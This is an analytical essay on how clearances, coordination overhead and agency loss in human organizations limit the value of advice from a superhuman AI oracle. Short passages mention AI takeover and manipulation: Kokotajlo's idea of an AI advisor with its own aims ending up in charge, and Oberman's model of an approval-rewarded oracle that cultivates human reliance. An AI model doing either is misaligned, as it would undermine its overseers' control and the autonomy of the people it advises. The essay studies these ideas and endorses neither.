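# Human organizations as the bottleneck on acting on superhuman advice

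## What it takes to act on superhuman advice

In writing on artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to act on the answers. If the answers are better than those of any human expert, the oracle's owner has superhuman advice, but still has only ordinary ministries, firms or armed forces to act on it. The value of the advice therefore depends partly on how quickly and faithfully those organizations can turn a plan into results.

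Advice beyond the reach of human experts already exists in some fields. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that the company's papers also settled a problem that an online collaboration of mathematicians had tried to solve a decade earlier.

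The idea of an oracle comes from work on AI safety. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examines ways of controlling it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with a "genie", a system that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. He argues that both ultimately make the same things possible, because an oracle's owner could reach the same result by asking for step-by-step instructions. He expects any initial difference in speed and convenience to be relatively small.

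That expectation is in tension with another passage in the same book. Bostrom writes that human-run organizations suffer from bureaucratic inefficiency and from staff whose aims differ from those of the whole, and that an AI system could avoid many of these problems because its components need not have preferences of their own. The owner of an oracle still faces all of them. *Superintelligence 15*, a post from an online reading group on the book, also treats speed as a bigger concern, suggesting that a daily check-in with an AI might cause little delay but that things could get very slow if a person had to understand every decision.

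Execution capacity is how much of a plan an organization can carry out, how fast and how faithfully, with the people, supplies and authority it has. Physics was indispensable to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the project also needed a large workforce to carry out its plans. According to Bostrom, it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the vast majority were construction workers or building operators.

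Capacity matters most when a leader is trying to get ahead of rivals. Bostrom warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. The term means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and Bostrom himself defines it as enough for complete world domination. The lead required depends on circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

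A project's lead over its competitors is also temporary. Bostrom lists six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb and the launching of satellites, and finds that the nearest competitor trailed the leader by one to 60 months. In a hypothetical case in the same chapter, one project reaches strong superintelligence three months before its closest rival reaches the point where an AI drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom counts that as a decisive lead, which the project could use to disable its competitors. If the leading system were an oracle, the project would have to complete every approval, delivery and training course in the plan within those three months.

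*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that decision-makers will be slow to use the AI assistance they already have, or will follow only the advice they find intuitively appealing. They can also rely on an adviser too heavily. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an oracle whose messages can raise the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. If its designers reward it for approval in each round, cultivating reliance becomes its best strategy once interactions run long enough. In one worked example, this happens in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. Both problems concern the person who consults the oracle. From here on, we assume that this person is willing to follow the advice, which the rest of the organization still has to carry out.

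### From answer to effect

Suppose a health minister asks an oracle how to end cholera in a province within a year. The answer is a plan to fit automatic chlorine dosers to 4,000 public water points, hire and train 500 technicians to look after them, and test the water every week.

The minister agrees at once, but a minister's agreement is rarely enough. The finance ministry has to release the money, a regulator has to license the dosers, and the provincial governor has to let the crews in. Each of these is a clearance point, where a separate actor must agree before the plan can go on. An oracle could draft all the applications in an afternoon and answer the likely objections before anyone raised them. It might also find a version of the plan that needs fewer signatures. But it could not sign on anyone's behalf or shorten a statutory 30-day notice period.

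Officials also need some reason to believe that the plan is sound, and no program can certify a cholera plan the way Lean, which checks proofs mechanically, can certify a mathematical result. Huiberts believed one of the optimization results without looking at its proof because it came with a Lean certificate. When an oracle's answers are hard to check, Bostrom suggests, people can verify a random sample and, if all of them are correct, put more trust in the rest. That would help officials trust an oracle with a track record, but the regulator would still not know whether this particular doser is safe, and may well want a field test that cannot be rushed.

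Next the ministry has to buy the dosers. Good advice could save a lot of time, since a wrong specification can delay the purchase by months. An oracle might choose a design that uses parts already in stock, or find a supplier nobody in the ministry had heard of. But the ministry still has to wait if the factory has a full order book, and chlorine still has to travel by ship and truck. If the budget covers 3,000 dosers, a better tender may stretch it to 3,500, but any more would require more money.

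Better advice could make it easier to hire and train 500 technicians by producing a shorter course, better selection of recruits, or a doser simple enough to learn in two days instead of two weeks. Recruits would still have to work out their notice, travel to the training centre, and practise. Some of a good technician's skill is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words, so even perfect written instructions may leave a gap. AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work while an AI system instructs them step by step, could narrow that gap.

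Crews in the field depend on one another. The installers cannot start until the drivers have delivered, and the laboratory cannot test samples until someone has collected them. An oracle could work out a better timetable than any planning office and revise it whenever someone reported a change. It could perhaps also answer every crew's questions at once, which no chief engineer can do. But someone must still read the new timetable, and the crews must be willing to follow it. People who have never worked together will also make mistakes in handovers that an experienced team gets right without discussion.

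Some of the plan will turn out to be wrong, if only because the ministry gave the oracle an out-of-date list of wells. An oracle that only answers questions cannot inspect the wells itself. Given accurate readings, it might identify in seconds a fault that would take engineers weeks to find. But a technician has to take the sample, the laboratory has to process it, and a district officer has to pass on a figure that may embarrass the district. If the remedy calls for a different doser, the plan goes back to the regulator and the supplier, with the same delays as before. Preventing an error avoids all these steps, so superhuman advice may save the most time by foreseeing errors. How much it saves depends on how many errors come from bad reasoning, which an oracle could correct, and how many come from facts that nobody had yet collected.

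### Two claims about the worth of advice

One view is that an organization's capacity to carry out advice limits how valuable the advice can be. Suppose the ministry's own experts would have needed 200 days to devise the cholera plan, and the organization needs 300 days to carry it out. An oracle that answers in a day cuts the total from 500 days to 301, or about 40 percent. An oracle a thousand times faster can save at most one more day.

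*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) presents a formal version of this argument. In its simulation, a searcher makes progress by testing hypotheses, most of which lead nowhere. Intelligence is the probability that the searcher picks the most productive hypothesis available; otherwise it picks at random. Because a test takes the same time whoever runs it, a searcher that picks well 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that picks well 10 percent of the time, however hard the problem. In a digital setting with quick tests, the smarter searcher was 8.6 times as fast. When Luuk added authorization delays to some of the hypotheses, the smarter searcher's advantage fell to 2.8 times. The delays slowed it proportionally more because it wasted so little time on anything else.

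The model shows clearly how a fixed delay reduces an advantage in thinking, but it is less informative about whether a clever planner could avoid the delay. Luuk measures the time until the searcher has completed every available gain, so the searcher can postpone but not skip the gains that need authorization. A real leader, by contrast, usually wants one result and may not care how it is reached.

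The opposing view is that a good enough adviser takes the organization's limits as given and plans around them. The 300 days in the cholera example apply to one particular plan. Perhaps most infections trace back to 150 of the 4,000 water points, and nurses who already visit those villages every week could treat the water with tablets from the ministry's own warehouse. That plan would need no new staff or licence, and the minister could order it alone. The ministry would get most of the benefit in a few weeks with the same execution capacity.

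The same reasoning appears in arguments about power. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on decisive strategic advantage, several people argued over how a few hundred Spaniards could conquer the Aztec and Inca empires. One objected that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, since it might act as a "strategic advisor" to one human faction in a war and end up in charge. Kokotajlo had in mind an AI with aims of its own, but an oracle advising a human owner could also look for people who are already organized and have reasons to act. The conquests are weaker evidence for this than they seem, though, because the Spanish also brought, without planning to, diseases to which the local population had no immunity. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano thought AI looked better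 suited to productive activity than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment.

The disagreement is about which plans an organization could carry out in the time available. An adviser can choose the best of these feasible plans. It can also advise the organization on how to make more plans feasible, by training people or changing the rules, but doing that takes time and must itself be feasible. People who believe in the cap think that human experts already find plans nearly as good as the best feasible one. Their opponents think that the range of feasible plans is enormous, that people have explored very little of it, and that it contains plans far better than any now in use. The adviser's intelligence does not settle which side is right. The answer probably also depends on the goal. It is easy to imagine a cheap shortcut to clean water, but harder to imagine one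 for a goal that needs thousands of ships or that rivals are working to block.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers would ideally test whether better advice improves results by running a randomized trial, an experiment that assigns a treatment by chance. Suppose a ministry has 200 district offices and a new advisory service. If offices choose whether to sign up, the well-run ones may sign up first, and they would have done better anyway. If a lottery picks 100 offices to receive the service, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. The service is then the likely cause of any gap in results that is too large for luck to explain.

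The finding is an average for those offices, with advice of that quality, over the months of the trial. Nobody can run a randomized trial on wars or national governments. A trial of advice from human consultants can show whether firms act on the advice they get, but it gives little guidance on how much more a far better adviser could achieve.

Other methods can help answer questions that trials cannot. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Luuk's, for example, shows what follows if delays are fixed, but not whether real delays are fixed. A case study can prove that something is possible, such as a small team doing in weeks what normally takes years, and often show how it happened. Case studies don't show how common such events are, because people tend to write about striking successes and disasters. Historical records of orders, deliveries and training are much better for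 estimating typical durations because they cover many ordinary cases. However, all of these records come from organizations with human advisers, and it is often hard to tell whether a delay was unavoidable or just badly managed.

Surveys can measure how many organizations report using a proven practice and what reasons they give for not using it. But respondents may describe their organizations too favorably, and a manager who blames a lack of money may never have tried very hard. Only forecasts directly address how organizations would act on advice from an adviser better than every human expert. Forecasts have no track record on that question, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions about people, machines and time most affect the answer.

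## Models of plans that need many people to agree

The minister in the cholera example needed consent from a finance ministry, a regulator and a governor. Many public programmes need far more approvals. The best-known study of such a programme is *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984), first published in 1973. Part of its subtitle is "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All", and the book supports this view with a short calculation. If the calculation is right, an oracle's owner could have an excellent plan that nobody opposes and still probably fail.

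### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1965 the US Congress funded public works to create jobs for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, focused on Oakland, California. It had $23 million in 1966 and announced that the programme would produce 3,000 jobs. In the part of the plan that became notorious, the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, would use federal money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar, and World Airways would lease it and hire unemployed local people to work there.

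O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland* that the project had money, local actors seemed to be in favour and there was little apparent conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Architects did not get contracts for the hangar until mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress acted. By the end of that year the EDA had spent roughly $10 million, and the project had created perhaps 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

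Most of the delay came from arguments about terms. The EDA wanted the right to take its money back if World Airways hired too few local people. The airline would not accept that risk and agreed only to submit a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected, and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used this to press for firmer promises on hiring, then rejected the request in early 1969. Construction made no progress in the meantime, and World Airways replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

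The training course did even worse. The whole plan depended on it, because few of the unemployed had the skills the new jobs required. The course needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, a California state department, and units of the federal departments of Labor and of Health, Education and Welfare. Reviews and negotiations went on for nearly two years, until Health, Education and Welfare vetoed the course in 1968.

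None of these organizations opposed jobs for the unemployed, but the EDA had to show Congress that its money led to hiring, the airline had to make a profit, and the Port had to pay its builders. Each could delay the others while protecting its own position. They also differed in how much they cared about speed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, describes a special task force of mostly young EDA staff whose job was to speed up the Oakland work. The agency's Washington staff apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that it made anything happen faster. Much of this was bargaining between separate organizations, which differs from agency loss, where a leader's subordinates do something other than what the leader ordered.

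Oakland's mayor, John Reading, denied that the programme had failed. He wrote to the *New York Times* that the Port had reported more than 5,000 new jobs at a terminal and an industrial park, about 40 percent of them held by minorities. Miernyk could not settle the dispute, because the regular employment figures combined five counties. He also counted more than $26 million of EDA spending on 53 Oakland projects by the end of 1972, so the hangar was only part of a larger effort. The hangar and the training course still failed, but the mayor's figure suggests that the Oakland programme as a whole may not have been a total failure.

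### The calculation

Pressman and Wildavsky counted the agreements the programme had needed. They found 30 decision points. Several actors often had to agree at the same point, and counting each actor's agreement separately gave 70 clearances.

Let p be the probability that any one actor agrees, and n the number of clearances. If every actor must agree, and each decides independently of the others, the probability that the whole plan survives is

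P = pⁿ

If a plan needs 70 clearances and each actor approves it with probability p = 0.99, the probability P that it gets them all is 0.49. With p = 0.95, P drops to 0.028, and with p = 0.90, to about 0.0006. For the plan to have a 90 percent chance overall, each actor would have to approve it about 99.85 percent of the time.

P falls so fast because the expected number of refusals is n × (1 − p). With 70 clearances, that is 0.7 refusals at p = 0.99 and seven at p = 0.90, so a plan that a single refusal can stop is unlikely to succeed at the lower value. Halving the number of clearances therefore helps about as much as halving the refusal rate. Starting from 70 clearances at p = 0.90, cutting the number to 35 raises P to 0.025, raising p to 0.95 raises P to 0.028, and doing both raises P to 0.17.

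Delay adds up even if everyone eventually says yes. If each of 70 clearances takes two weeks and has to wait for the one before, the process takes 140 weeks, or about two years and eight months. If all the actors at each of the 30 decision points could review the plan at the same time, the process would take 60 weeks.

The Oakland project took much longer than either figure, and the delay was very uneven. The talks about the training course alone lasted about as long as fifty ordinary two-week clearances. An average time per clearance can therefore mislead, since one or two hard negotiations may account for much of the total.

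### What happens when people can ask again

Elinor Bowen replied to the calculation in a 1982 article, which *The Journal of Public Policy in perspective* (2011) reprinted as one of five from the journal's past issues. Bowen still treated agreement as a matter of probability but dropped some of the restrictions. In the original calculation, everyone has to agree, nobody's answer affects anyone else's, and a refusal is final. Bowen also considered cases where one success out of several is enough, and cases where one actor's decision changes the chances of the next. The prospects looked much better, and the mathematics could now represent how officials already persist, package clearances together, start bandwagons and scale policies down.

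Asking again after a refusal has the largest effect. Suppose each actor has a 0.90 chance of agreeing to a request, and the planners can ask up to three times, with the same independent chance each time. The probability that an actor refuses all three requests is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each clearance then succeeds with probability 0.999, and all 70 succeed with probability 0.93. The repeated requests add little time, because most actors agree at the first one. Each clearance takes 1.11 requests on average, so a sequence of 140 weeks grows to about 155.

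This argument depends on repeated requests being independent. An official who refused because a form was incomplete may agree next month, but one who refused because the plan would take money from the official's own department will probably refuse again. If half of the 10 percent refusal rate comes from such settled opposition, repeated requests cannot raise the probability of each clearance above 0.95, and the plan's chance of success stays below 3 percent. Bowen's reply can therefore be right about the first kind of refusal and the original calculation about the second. Oakland had both kinds. The hangar project went on after the Port's overrun request failed, but a veto ended the training course.

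Packaging means getting one decision on several matters at once. If planners could combine the 70 clearances into seven packages of ten, and each package had a 90 percent chance of approval, the plan would have a 48 percent chance of getting through. This assumes that a package of ten requests is as easy to approve as a single request, which is doubtful because an actor who dislikes one item can block the other nine.

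In a bandwagon, people become more likely to agree once others have. Say the first ten actors each have a 0.90 chance of agreeing, but if all ten agree, the remaining sixty see that the plan is going ahead and their chance rises to 0.99 each. The plan's overall chance is then 19 percent, about 300 times what it would be if all seventy had a 0.90 chance. Unlike in the original formula, the order in which people are asked matters, so planners would want to begin with people whose agreement impresses others.

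Finally, planners can settle for partial success. If the 70 clearances belong to seven separate projects with ten clearances each, then at p = 0.90 each project has a 35 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that all seven succeed is still one in 1,600, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 percent. Whether partial success is useful depends on the goal. A city that wanted jobs would be glad to have two or three of the projects, while an airline with a hangar and no trained mechanics would have gained very little.

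### How much the calculation proves

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested how sensitive the model was to its assumptions and concluded that its "proof" depended on them and on the way the computation was done. He also looked for an empirical basis for the range of probabilities and found none. This is a serious problem because moving from 0.99 to 0.90 changes the chance of success from about even to almost zero.

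The Oakland case cannot establish the value of p. With 70 clearances, a programme would fail about 51 percent of the time if p were 0.99 and nearly 100 percent of the time if p were 0.90, so one failure is only about twice as likely at the lower value. The case is even weaker evidence if researchers chose it because it had gone badly. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) describes a generation of research that set out to explain failures through detailed case studies. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to a gripping story after the event.

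By the end of 1972 the EDA had taken part in 2,750 public works projects across the country, according to Miernyk. Some of these may not have been finished, and most of the money went to local amenities, including many water and sewer systems, which probably needed fewer agreements than the hangar did. Still, an agency whose typical project had one chance in 1,600 probably would not have got so many under way.

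Alexander also found that the model fits only one special case of how organizations carry out policies, and suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, which reverses one of the model's assumptions. Two organizations that need each other have a reason to reach agreement and to keep talking after a refusal. The Port wanted a tenant and World Airways wanted a hangar, which may be why neither withdrew in 1968. But their dependence also gave each a way to threaten the other, and World Airways apparently did threaten to leave.

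Researchers could use records of approvals to check how often real plans need many independent agreements, with no second chance after a refusal. This would include counting how often people who were refused tried again and succeeded.

### Which parts an adviser could change

An oracle could reduce the number of clearances by proposing a different plan. For example, the EDA might have offered to pay any Oakland employer for each long-term unemployed person it hired, which would have required no hangar and perhaps far fewer clearances. But some clearances are required by the goal or the source of the money, so a different plan would still need them. A federal agency must follow the rules on federal spending whichever plan it chooses, and changing those rules requires a new round of agreements, usually among more people.

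The chance that each actor agrees also depends on the plan. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, builds models in which a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He examines how the designers of ten pieces of environmental legislation could spread the costs and benefits, for instance by phasing a measure in or coupling it with other legislation. A superhuman adviser might be very good at this. It could search thousands of combinations for one that leaves every necessary actor slightly better off, and human negotiators surely miss many such combinations.

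Sometimes no such combination exists. Someone had to find the extra $5 million for the hangar, and good analysis could not make that sum acceptable to everyone unless it also turned up savings or another source of money. A rival who gains from the plan's failure is even harder to win over. If one indispensable actor has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the plan's chance cannot exceed 10 percent, however eager the other 69 are. The best advice may then be to find a plan that does not need the rival. The other side may also have an oracle, and could use it to bargain harder.

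Putting decisions in a better order is probably the safest gain, since it requires nobody to change their mind. An oracle could work out which reviews can run at the same time, and which decisions to seek first because a refusal would end the plan. In Oakland, the EDA could have sought a decision on the training course before it announced 3,000 jobs. Health, Education and Welfare might still have said no, but the EDA would have had time to look for another course.

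The value of an oracle's advice also depends on why a programme is failing. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, observe that people often blame poor planning for a programme that failed because it was badly carried out. They also point out that a government can deliver a policy exactly as intended and achieve little because the policy was ill-conceived. An oracle's owner should expect the largest improvement in ill-conceived programmes. When a sound plan is waiting for a signature, the gain depends on whether the person who must sign has an objection that a better plan could meet.

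## Models and measurements of the cost of coordination

After everyone agrees to a plan, the people carrying it out still have to keep their work consistent. The time and effort this takes is called coordination overhead. It tends to grow with the number of people, so a leader with a superhuman plan cannot always carry it out faster by adding staff.

### Why extra people can slow a project down

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, in the mid-1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it was late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) argued that managers wrongly treat people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable only when people can divide a task without talking to each other, as in reaping wheat. A pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to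 it. Brooks thought much software work was similar to pregnancy in this way, because programmers have to find and fix many faults one after another.

Most large jobs lie between these extremes, and adding people to them has two costs. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the cost of training rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. The cost of communication can rise much faster. If each of n people has to coordinate separately with every other, the number of links is

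n(n − 1)/2

which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100.

Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three programmers four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them while the other two keep working, leaving seven person-months of work for a team of five. The job would then finish after about 4.4 months, compared with five for the original three. But the team must also divide the work again, which wastes some of what it has done, and spend longer on testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as without the extra people. For that to be true, redividing the work and the extra testing would have to take about three person-months, but he gave no measurement of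 either. He called his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", an outrageous oversimplification.

The formula for links also implies a best team size. Suppose a job needs 1,000 person-days of work that people can divide freely, and each person must spend half a day coordinating with each colleague. With n people, the job takes

T = 1000/n + (n − 1)/2 days

The job takes ten people about 105 days, 45 people 44 days, and 100 people 60 days. If an adviser cut the coordination time per colleague to a quarter, the best team size would double from about 45 to about 90, and the job would take 22 days.

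Real organizations avoid most of the possible links. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 450 links within teams and 45 between leaders, a tenth of the 4,950 possible. But a question from one team to another then has to pass through two leaders, who may be busy or may garble it. Modular work, in which people agree in advance how the parts will fit together, also saves links because nobody needs to follow what happens inside other parts. However, Brooks estimated that a program built and tested to fit into a larger system takes at least three times as much effort as one that stands alone. Small teams have few links but can take too long on large projects. Brooks calculated that ten excellent programmers would have needed about ten years to produce OS/360.

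### The limit on gains from faster planning

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation cannot save more time than that part takes. The same is true of a project, as in the cholera example. If planning takes a fraction f of the total time and an adviser makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

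Suppose planning takes 20 percent of a project's time and execution takes 80 percent. Planning ten times faster makes the project 1.22 times as fast, and instant planning makes it 1.25 times as fast.

This limit assumes that execution takes as long as before. An instant plan that also halved the execution time would make the project 2.5 times as fast. Advice could shorten execution even if the tasks stayed the same, because part of that time goes to coordination. If people spend a quarter of the execution time keeping their work consistent, an instant plan that also removed the need for this would make the project 1.67 times as fast. Most of an oracle's value would then come from its effect on execution, which takes up 80 percent of the original time.

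### Weak links

Amdahl's law is about time, but badly done work can also ruin a plan that runs on schedule. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 deals with this. As Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains, the name comes from the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version of the model, each task preserves some fraction q of a product's possible value, and output is proportional to

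q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This is the same multiplication as in the Oakland calculation, but with the quality of work in place of the chance of consent.

Suppose planning is one of ten tasks, and an organization performs the other nine at q = 0.95. Raising planning from 0.8 to a perfect 1 increases output from 50 to 63 percent of the maximum. If the other nine tasks are at 0.8, the same improvement increases output only from 11 to 13 percent. Perfect advice therefore adds nearly five times as much output in the more competent organization, so an oracle's owner may gain a lot from improving the organization first.

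Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a related model of the whole economy, in which the output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the weakest task, even if every other task has infinite output. At σ = ½ the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is Amdahl's law for steps done one after another. As σ approaches zero, total output approaches the output of the weakest task.

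Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

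In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation follows historical patterns. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will happen sooner and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. For an oracle, which leaves every physical task to people or other machines, that disagreement matters less than how strongly the tasks within one ministry or firm limit each other, which a model of the whole economy cannot determine.

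### What happens to output as teams grow

Researchers have measured the effect of team size most closely in open-source software, where public records show who changed which file and when. Scholtes and colleagues (2016) studied 58 projects, each with more than 50 contributors. They measured output by how many characters people changed, and in every project output per person fell as the team grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes how the 2016 study used the pattern of developers editing one another's code as a stand-in for coordination overhead. The results suggested that growing overhead was one cause of the fall.

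Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi had reported the opposite in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014). They measured output in 164 projects by counting edited files, and found that in most projects it grew faster than the team. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects. Most of theirs had fewer than 50 contributors, and they thought rising returns stopped at around 30 to 50 contributors.

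In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) checked this by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. They also removed a source of bias from each method.

| Method | Rising returns in Sornette's projects | Rising returns in Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
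| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The method clearly mattered more than the choice of projects. Sornette's team had apparently kept only statistically significant results, which tends to discard cases where team size made little difference. Scholtes's team had included each project's first days on the hosting site GitHub, when a few people may upload code they wrote earlier. Such uploads make small teams look extraordinarily productive.

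About half of the original gap remains after correcting both problems and using all the projects. Part of that may come from how the researchers counted team members. Sornette's team counted people active in the same five days, so a busy week before a release would show both more people and more work, even if neither caused the other. Scholtes's team counted everyone active over 295 days, including people who made one small change and left.

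Among the other studies that Gut and Goldman review, Gote and colleagues found slightly rising returns below 20 contributors and mostly falling returns above that. Lavazza and colleagues, using industry data, usually found no clear effect in either direction. All these studies are observational, and edit counts are a poor measure of software quality. They suggest that coordination overhead is a real problem for large teams, but much smaller than the number of possible links between members would imply. Some of the projects had thousands of contributors, who could not all have coordinated with one another.

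### One person with AI in place of a pair

If an adviser can supply what a colleague would have contributed, a project needs fewer people and therefore fewer links between them. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. The 791 professionals who took part spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool based on the language model GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

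Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6 percent), individuals with AI 0.37 higher (about 10 percent) and pairs with AI 0.39 higher (also about 10 percent). One person with AI therefore did at least about as well as two people without it. Among those with AI, pairs and individuals had nearly the same average score, but about 15 percent of pairs produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 8 percent of individuals. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

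The AI seems to have provided some of the missing colleague's knowledge. Among staff working alone without it, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used the AI. Executives had told the researchers that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet, so a tool that makes some of those meetings unnecessary could save the trouble of scheduling them as well as the hours spent in them.

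The AI helped less with judgement. Each participant or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while pairs with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The evaluators also saw no significant difference in how feasible the proposals were, which matters to an organization that has to carry them out.

The trial cannot show whether AI would reduce overhead among hundreds of people, because a pair has only one link. It also ended with a written proposal, so nobody had to manufacture or sell anything. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so a current system might well improve the proposals more, but the trial would still not test execution.

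### What a shared planner could take over

An oracle could do more than replace a colleague if everyone on a project consulted the same one. In the earlier example, 100 people needed 60 days because each spent almost 50 of those days coordinating with the other 99. If each person instead spent two days in total reporting to the oracle and reading its answers, the number of links would fall from 4,950 to 100, and the job would take 12 days.

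A shared planner would therefore remove much of the work of finding out what other people are doing and deciding who should do what. It could also reduce the time experienced staff spend on training. In Brooks's example, an oracle that taught the two newcomers would have let the third experienced programmer keep working. But the newcomers would still need time to learn. If each of the 100 people needs ten days of training before starting, the job takes 22 days instead of 12, and hiring more people cannot bring it below 12.

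As in the cholera plan, some steps would still have to wait for others, and new teams would still need practice. A shared planner could also create new problems, since one wrong report could mislead all 100 people at once, where before it might have misled one team. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which teams did worse overall with an AI that outperformed humans at the task, because trust fell and coordination broke down.

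The planner also depends on what people choose to tell it. If two crews want the same truck, each has a reason to describe its job as more urgent, so even a perfect planner may send the truck to the wrong place.

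## Why subordinates do not carry out orders as given

A crew that exaggerates how badly it needs a truck knows its real need, which the planner doesn't, and gains by hiding it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, such as a minister, wants something done. The agent, such as a technician, does the work, knows more about it and has other interests. These differences in knowledge and interests lead to agency loss, the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does.

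### Hidden effort, hidden information and unmeasured work

In the cholera plan, each of the 500 technicians looks after eight water points. The ministry receives their test results but cannot see whether they visited the wells, so their effort is hidden. The usual remedy is to check on people and penalize those who skip work. Suppose a skipped day is worth b to a technician, the ministry detects it with probability d, officials impose the penalty in a fraction e of detected cases, and the penalty costs the technician F. A technician who cares only about money will work if

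d × e × F > b

If b is $10, F is $30, and the ministry detects half of all skipped days and acts on every one it detects, the expected penalty is $15 and the technician works. If the ministry detects every skipped day but acts on only a quarter of them, the expected penalty is $7.50 and the technician stays home.

Technicians also have information that the ministry lacks. If the ministry asks how many wells one person can manage, a technician who could manage twelve has good reason to answer eight. An oracle could compare 500 answers and pick out the odd ones, but that would not help much if everyone understated the number.

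Rewards can also pull effort away from work that nobody measures. Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) explain in *The devil is in the details* that monitoring one part of a job may not improve results that depend on several parts, and can make them worse if people lose motivation for the rest. Technicians paid for each water sample will probably take more samples and put off repairs. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer may do better with a flat wage than with a bonus for whatever is easiest to measure.

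### Orders that change on the way down

Orders can go wrong even if everyone wants the same thing. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled this as control loss. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a is the same at every step, the fraction that survives in an organization with n levels is

A = aⁿ⁻¹

In an organization with seven levels, an order from the top passes through six hand-offs. If each one preserves 90 percent of the leader's intent, 53 percent reaches the bottom. The 90 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 98 percent per hand-off, 89 percent would reach the bottom, and at 80 percent, only 26 percent would.

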